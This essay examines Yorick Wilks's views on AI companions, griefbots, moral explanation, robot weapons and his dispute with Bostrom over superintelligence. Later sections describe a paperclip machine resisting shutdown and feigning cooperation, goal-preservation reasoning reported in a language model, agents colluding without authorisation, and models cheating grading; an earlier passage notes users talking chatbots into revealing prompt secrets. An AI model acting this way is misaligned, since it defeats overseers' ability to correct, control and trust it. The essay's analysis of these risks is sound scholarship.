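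This was one of his better predictions. In 2025, American prosecutors cited a man's ChatGPT records when they charged him with starting a fire that became one of the worst in Los Angeles's history. The same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that users' most intimate conversations had no such legal protection and that a court could make the company hand them over. He said this ought to change.

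Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, doubted that anyone should tell a companion secrets. She suggested "Conversationalists, maybe – but confidants?" as the abstract of her very short chapter, *Conversationalists and confidants*. Most secrets are kept from some people but not others. A human friend usually knows without being told that Tommy mustn't hear something, because it would upset him or embarrass the person who said it. Boden asked how a companion could know this, and whether its owner would always remember to tell it.

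Wilks replied that people have less natural discretion than Boden supposed, and that a fact marked "never tell this to Tommy" was relatively simple to code. That was true for a database like the Senior Companion's, but such a rule is harder to enforce with a language model. A current chatbot can often work out that Tommy shouldn't hear about his surprise party. But if its prompt contains the secret and an instruction not to reveal it, a determined Tommy may still talk it into telling him. The dependable solution is still the one Wilks had in mind, in which ordinary software withholds the secret from the model whenever Tommy is using it.

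Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, interviewed fifteen users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. They distinguished privacy towards the chatbot from privacy towards the company that runs it. They found that users brought habits from personal relationships to the chatbot while remaining aware of the company, a second party that people usually don't have to consider with a human friend.

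Users can usually delete their conversations from the company's servers, but in 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep even deleted chats for several months as possible evidence in a copyright case. The arrangement Wilks wanted is now technically possible, since anyone with a good enough computer can run an open model at home and keep the memories there. Few people do, and the old people he was thinking of would need somebody to set it up.

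O'Hara and another contributor, Will Lowe, asked whether a companion is another being or an extension of its owner. O'Hara thought neither description fits well. A companion acts independently, so it is more than a tool, but its purposes and much of its knowledge come from one person, so it isn't fully separate. He took his title from Arius, the fourth-century priest who held that God the Son was a separate being from God the Father, and he expected similar difficulty in deciding how many beings a person, an avatar and a furry handbag are. Lowe, in *Identifying your accompanist*, called the choice "a tactical question" and would settle it by asking which way of designing and regulating companions works better.

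On privacy, Lowe seems to be right. Wilks compares the companion to a priest or a doctor, a separate person whose conversations with the owner are protected as confidences. If the companion is instead part of its owner's mind, searching it is more like reading thoughts, which suggests stronger protection. But a court could also treat it as a diary, which courts often admit as evidence. The metaphor doesn't settle the question, so legislators would do better to decide first what they want to protect.

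### Talking to the dead

Wilks thought companions could let people go on talking to their relatives forever. He told Archives of IT that he had never asked his mother where she met his father. If she had spent her old age talking to a companion, he said, she might have told it, and he could have asked it after her death. He had seen a gravestone in Italy with a small solar panel and a video of the dead person talking, and he thought a companion could do this much better. He found the idea "quite fun", though he said some people found it terrible.

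His example combines an archive of what his mother actually said with an imitation that speaks as she would have and answers questions she never considered. An archive can show that it has no record of where the couple met. A language model in the role of his mother may produce a charming story about a dance hall, and her son would have no way to check it.

O'Hara thought great-grandchildren might question a companion about someone they barely remembered, and a doctor might ask it whether an unconscious patient would want life support. He thought both uses would depend entirely on how well the companion's model fitted the person, and he gave good reasons to expect the fit to worsen. A companion that keeps learning from the internet, or corrects memories it judges to be false, could drift away from the person it represents, as Plato's Socrates did. Socrates wrote nothing himself, and in Plato's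 early dialogues he seems to resemble the real man, but in the late ones, written decades after his death, he has become a mouthpiece for Plato's own philosophy.

Before founding Replika, Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in 2015. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), by the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, describes some likely abuses of chatbots that imitate the dead, using imagined cases. In one, a woman's simulated grandmother starts recommending a food delivery service once the free trial ends. In another, a dying man secretly pays for a 20-year subscription, and his children can't stop the messages because the contract was his.

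Wilks foresaw part of this in 2010, when he wrote that new laws would be needed on the ownership, inheritance and destruction of companions. He imagined an owner saying that something must never reach the children, "even when I am gone". But his proposals mostly protect the person who has died. The imagined father got what he wanted, but his children needed a way to turn him off.

### The moral orthosis

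In his last years Wilks proposed that companions also explain people's own behaviour to them. He called this kind of companion a moral orthosis. An orthosis is a support, such as a brace, worn on a part of the body that needs help, whereas a prosthesis replaces a missing part. Wilks borrowed the word "orthosis" from Kenneth Ford, who ran the Florida institute where Wilks worked.

Engineers often can't say why a trained neural network made a particular decision, and both the American defence establishment and the European Union have demanded explanations. Wilks thought the same was true of people: "we don't know why they do what they do". He doubted that anyone applies rules or adds up consequences before acting, though philosophers of ethics tend to describe people as doing so. A companion that had listened to someone for decades could draw on that person's habits, tastes, history and confessions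 to suggest why they had behaved badly at a funeral, much as a priest, a therapist or a mother might. A similar, separate program could explain a self-driving car's decisions.

Wilks accepted that such explanations would be reconstructions and compared them to the work of a court, which hears rival accounts of an act and picks the best. But the best account may still be false. In 2005, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and fluently explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

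Language models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked a version of Claude, the company's model, how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method that schools teach, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. When the researchers traced the model's computation, they found that it had estimated the total along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two.

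As that experiment shows, researchers can stop a model, change one part of its internal activity and see whether its answer changes, so they can sometimes prove an explanation of the answer false. They can't yet do this with a person. A moral orthosis for people would therefore have to rely on behaviour, while one for machines could come to use measurements of their internal activity.

Behaviour can still rule out some explanations. Suppose a man refuses to lend his brother money and says that he never lends to anyone. His companion has a record of him lending his sister the same amount in March, so the general rule can't be the reason. An old quarrel with his brother would fit both facts, and it would also predict that he will refuse his brother's next request, even one that takes no money or effort. A companion with years of records could test explanations this way better than most friends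 could. But it would have to tell its owner when the explanation that fits is unflattering, and a company that depends on monthly subscriptions may not want it to.

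## Whether AI is dangerous: Wilks against Bostrom

While Wilks was planning lifelong companions, other writers were warning that AI might kill everyone. The most influential was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) won praise from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. Wilks answered it at an Oxford seminar in May 2017 and then in an AI Magazine article, *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?* (Wilks, 2017). He called superintelligence an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" that belonged more to science fiction than to AI. He accepted that AI might have bad social effects, as the internet perhaps already had, but saw no reason yet to expect the end of civilisation.

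He returned to the subject at Gresham College in May 2019. His slides, *Will there be Superintelligence and will it hate us?* (Wilks, 2019), open with a poll in which 57% of 1,004 American voters called AI a threat to the human race, a view he set out to refute.

A month later he published a short popular book, *Artificial Intelligence: Modern Magic or Dangerous Future?* (Wilks, 2019). He told Archives of IT that the publishers had wanted a title like that to catch attention. Most of the book explains how AI works, with chapters on logic, the web, language, learning and vision. Two chapters cover companions, and one covers war, ethics, automation and religion. According to a review by the science writer Brian Clegg, Wilks concludes that AI is nowhere near general intelligence and seems unlikely to reach it. He takes some dangers seriously, such as the influence of algorithms that nobody understands,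 but thinks many popular fears are groundless.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argues that a machine able to do AI research could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If it took only days or weeks, whoever started it first might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to stop any rival from catching up. The result would be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

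Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (what an agent wants for its own sake), so a very clever machine need not be kind. His thesis of instrumental convergence is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. His example is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview published by Oxford University Press, he says it might kill people because they could switch it off, and because their atoms could be used to make more paperclips. Good behaviour in tests would prove little, since a weak machine would have reason to cooperate until it was strong.

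Wilks complained that Bostrom predicted catastrophe too confidently. Bostrom said in the interview that nobody knew when superintelligence would come, and that the experts he had surveyed gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century. But he was much surer of what would follow, because he thought most final goals would lead a sufficiently capable machine to destroy humanity.

### Who knows the technology

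Wilks advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask first whether the author had any hands-on experience of it. Joseph Weizenbaum did, having built the chatbot ELIZA before he warned people about it. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) thought Bostrom failed this test, and his best evidence was Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Bostrom had suggested that a system like Watson would be at least weakly superintelligent once it held something like the Library of Congress. Wilks replied that Watson understood nothing it read. It could press the buzzer faster than a person, and it applied the information extraction and question-answering methods of the 1990s, which Wilks had worked on for years and judged correctly.

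Wilks also doubted that Bostrom knew enough science to say which problems would need a superintelligence. One of Bostrom's examples was protein folding. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of most proteins in a standard test with high accuracy, and it could do nothing else. Wilks's doubt was therefore reasonable, but the result isn't very comforting, because it means powerful abilities can arrive long before a general superintelligence.

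Wilks made mistakes too. A reader complained on Goodreads that Wilks thought computers couldn't read handwritten addresses, when Dutch sorting machines were already doing so.

His test no longer favours the sceptics. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. At the same event Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech considers such fears misplaced, according to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, but he is a professor of public policy who has studied information technology for four decades, so Wilks would have had to trust Hinton over him.

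Expert opinion doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because the experts disagree. Goudarzi (2025), in *Introduction*, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as saying there is "nowhere near a consensus view" on the next decade of AI.

Wilks complained more specifically that Bostrom pictured AI as a reasoning machine with goals when the field had moved on to big data and machine learning. That was fair in 2019 but is now badly out of date. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which Wilks called "relatively simple", to train language models to plan and carry out long tasks. In *(Automated) planning for tomorrow*, which Wilks cited, Geist (2017) had argued that much depended on whether programs became good at planning, and that a breakthrough there might fully realise both the promise and the peril of AI.

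### Speed and the equation

Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence: one that thinks faster than people, one made of many minds working together, and one that thinks better. He says any of them could develop the technology to create the others. Wilks couldn't see why. Calculators had been extremely fast for decades without becoming intelligent, and the brain is slow by electronic standards. With a superfast mind, he said, he might instantly work out statistics about the subscribers in a telephone directory as he flipped through it, but his hands would turn the pages no faster.

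Bostrom's claim, however, is about research. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person could do a thousand years of thinking in one year, and could spend some of it designing a better mind. Wilks's objection about slow hands is still a good one where research requires experiments, because cells grow and metals corrode at their usual pace, but it matters much less in mathematics or programming. Wilks also credited the success of deep learning partly to larger processors, which could carry out calculations that people had only imagined before. More computation had therefore already improved quality, and language models now often solve harder problems when given longer to work on them.

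Bostrom summarises the growth of intelligence in an equation:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort spent improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", how strongly it resists improvement. Wilks called this decorative mathematics and suspected that Bostrom had borrowed it from Ohm's law, in which current equals voltage divided by resistance. But he liked Bostrom's comparison with a jigsaw, which goes quickly at the edges, slows in the middle and speeds up again near the end.

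Nobody can measure I, O or R, so the equation can't be used to make a forecast, but it does show what the disagreement is about. Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, so that O equals I, that I and R both start at 1, and that time is measured in years. If R stays the same, growth is exponential and the machine is about 20 times as intelligent after three years. If R rises in step with I, growth is linear and the machine is only four times as intelligent after three years. If R falls as I rises, so that R equals 1/I, the equation gives infinite intelligence after one year, which means only that some limit outside the equation must intervene.

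An intelligence explosion therefore depends on whether each improvement makes the next one much harder. Edward Geist, who studies nuclear strategy, argued that it does in a review of Bostrom's book, which Transcend Media Service reprinted as *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). He said AI researchers had learned this through decades of bitter experience. Since then, developers have had to multiply their computing power repeatedly to keep progress going, which partly supports him. But they have managed to do so, and AI now does some of the research.

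### Why a machine would keep its goals

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to keep the final goal it starts with, but Wilks found it "quite unclear why". People change their goals when circumstances change. A superintelligence could by definition override its programmers, so its goals would stay fixed only if it chose to keep them. Wilks said Bostrom never explains this choice. He added that fixed goals would be almost a death sentence for any life form, because they would prevent it from adapting.

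Bostrom does explain it, in the seventh chapter of *Superintelligence*, where he calls it goal-content integrity. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose the paperclip machine considers rewriting itself to want postage stamps. It can foresee that it would then make stamps, and that there would be fewer paperclips. That is a bad result by its present standard, the only one it has, so it leaves its goal alone, although it could easily change it. A mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them, for much the same reason.

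Such a machine could still adapt, as a chess program may change its plan at every move while always aiming at checkmate. Evolution selects against creatures that can't change their methods. Bostrom also lists exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals if others could inspect them and would deal only with agents they trusted.

Wilks would have done better to question whether AI systems have definite final goals. Developers adjust a neural network until it behaves well enough rather than entering a goal directly, and what goal it ends up with, if any, is hard to determine. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same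 reasoning could preserve bad ones. This is close to the reasoning Bostrom predicted, though a model that reasons this way only occasionally may not have a stable goal to protect.

### One superintelligence or several

Wilks asked how Bostrom could know that there would be only one superintelligence. If people built several, he saw no reason for them to fight until one remained, since cooperation, especially with equals, seemed to him a mark of intelligence. A lone superintelligence would also have to avoid creating others in case they turned on it, a scenario Wilks compared to science fiction about children killing their parents.

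Bostrom's answer depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If that takes a few days, a project that is six months ahead will finish before its rivals begin. If it takes years, rivals have time to catch up, and he devotes a chapter to worlds with several powerful AIs. So far events look more like the slow case, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models of roughly similar ability.

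But the superintelligences Wilks was talking about could cooperate with each other without including people, so their cooperation would not guarantee people's safety. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires a single decision-making agency, which could be a group of AIs that had agreed to act together. In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be working separately found ways to communicate and cooperated on things nobody had authorised.

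### Hostility and reverence

Wilks also said that Bostrom never explains where a superintelligence's final values would come from or why they should be hostile to humans. He pointed out that most religions worship humanity's creator without particular assumptions about how intelligent that creator is. He suggested that a superintelligence might feel the same about the people who made it, even if it knew they were less clever than itself. He thought this at least as plausible as Bostrom's view.

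Bostrom doesn't claim that the values would be hostile, and the paperclip machine in his example isn't. In the Oxford University Press interview, he says most of the goals in question aren't evil in themselves but lead to sub-goals that people would not survive. Torres (2017) made the same point with ants in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, a reply to another sceptic, Michael Shermer. Builders of a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they want the land and the ants can't stop them. Wilks knew this part of the argument, since his slides list orthogonality and instrumental convergence among Bostrom's premises. But he laughed at the paperclip example as a version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice and never said which premise was false.

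The comparison with religion is weak. Worshippers have generally believed that their god was more powerful than they were and could reward or punish them, whereas a superintelligence would know that its makers were weaker than it was and could do neither. Knowing one's origins doesn't produce obedience either, since people who know that natural selection shaped them to have children still use contraception.

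A better argument against Bostrom, close to the one Wilks made, is that developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. They train models on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, so the results may be much friendlier than an average possible mind, even if most possible goals are dangerous, as Bostrom argues. Christiano's warning is partly an answer to this. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to cheat the grading. That would provide the explanation Wilks said was missing, of where bad values come from, without assuming that models start out hostile.

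Wilks also objected that people wrongly expect machines to calculate consequences, when a programmer could give them rules such as "never kill a human". But he undermined this objection himself when he said that a self-driving car can't use that rule to decide what to do if it can't avoid hitting somebody.

### "Both difficult, and urgent"

At the end of the lecture, Wilks said that superintelligence was "highly unlikely to come about in the way Bostrom imagines". The same year, he and Marius Dorobantu, a scholar of theology and AI, published an article on the moral orthosis. In it they call alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals agree with people's even after it becomes far more intelligent than they are, "both difficult, and urgent", and say nobody has any idea how to solve it. They had a version ready in January 2019, four months before the Gresham lecture, so their view of alignment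 can't be a later change of mind.

"Difficult" fits with the lecture, where Wilks called getting a superintelligence to do what people want the key unanswered question in Bostrom's book. "Urgent" is harder to explain. An unlikely disaster can be urgent if it would be terrible and preparing for it would take a long time, and Torres argued for caution on roughly those grounds while accepting that the danger might be overhyped. Wilks didn't make this argument in the lecture, where he said only that people are bad at estimating and handling very unlikely disasters, given that they fail to deal with far likelier ones such as global warming. The passage is short and mainly introduces the question of whose values a machine should have, and Dorobantu may have written it. But Wilks put his name to it and never explained how it fitted with his criticism of Bostrom.

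### Ordinary dangers

Wilks ended the lecture with Geist's warning that AI could be extremely dangerous by "amplifying human stupidity". In Geist's view, AI could threaten human survival without being cleverer than people, just by making the familiar threats of the twentieth century faster, cheaper and more deadly. Wilks cited Geist's 2017 article for these words, but they come from an earlier review, Geist (2015), *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*.

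Geist was thinking particularly of nuclear weapons. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon, for example by improving surveillance. Several countries hide missiles in submarines so that they can retaliate after an attack. If an enemy's drones could find the submarines, a government might fear losing them and be tempted to fire first.

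Wilks didn't always take Geist's point into account himself. In his slides, he lists dangers that researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere had predicted, and answers them with precedents. Drones might hunt down individuals, but James Bond films had shown assassins for decades. Faked videos had a forerunner in spliced sound recordings, and machines had been taking jobs since the weaving machine. To the fear that AI might set off an atomic bomb, he replied that this still took "two keys and four arms". These precedents don't answer Geist's point that old threats were becoming easier to carry out. Splicing a tape convincingly took skill and equipment, but anyone can now fake a video at home. The two keys are also no protection if the people holding them are frightened and decide to turn them.

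Wilks was generally optimistic that AI would supply remedies for the problems it created. He told Archives of IT that his old group at Sheffield had done excellent work on detecting fake news automatically. He recommended countering deliberately malicious AI by limiting closed software, so that outsiders could inspect what a group was building. Inspection is useful, but open models also let malicious users remove the safeguards.

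### Robot weapons

Wilks's most controversial view was that robot weapons "are the answer". Noel Sharkey, a colleague from Sheffield who campaigns against such weapons, disagreed. He argued mainly that no machine could reliably tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. Wilks (2019), in *War, Weapons and Ethics*, answered that this was an argument about performance, not principle, and that it would weaken as machines improved. He added that soldiers had always killed the wrong people, and he expected machines to do better with more research, just as he expected self-driving cars to crash less often than human drivers.

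Some of the evidence in his slides is awkward for his argument. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system, which could fire with little human oversight, successfully engaged nine enemy missiles but twice mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. The slides give Dresden and Hiroshima as examples of how badly people distinguish soldiers from civilians, but the commanders knew they were bombing cities, so better recognition software would not have changed their orders.

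The laws of war also require proportionality, which means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Wilks listed this requirement but never addressed it. Proportionality is harder for a machine than recognition, because no sensor can measure how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. Wilks also reported the writer Dave Grossman's claim that most soldiers go to great lengths to avoid killing and that about 10% do nearly all the killing. Historians dispute such figures, but if they are even roughly right, human reluctance to kill, which robots lack, has saved many lives.

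Wilks hoped that automated war would be so devastating that it might stop war altogether. He wanted Britain to give up aircraft carriers and build 10,000 small cars with guns on them, because he thought nobody would then dare to invade. The war in Ukraine has borne out his preference for cheap, numerous weapons, since small drones have destroyed tanks and ships worth far more. But the drones didn't stop the war, which went on for years.

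The use of AI in the war on Iran in 2026 fits Geist's warning better than Wilks's hope. Newsweek reported that Maven, an American targeting system, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Wilks defended robot weapons by comparing their mistakes with those of soldiers. In Iran soldiers used the software, and at more than 40 targets an hour there was less time to catch the mistakes of either.
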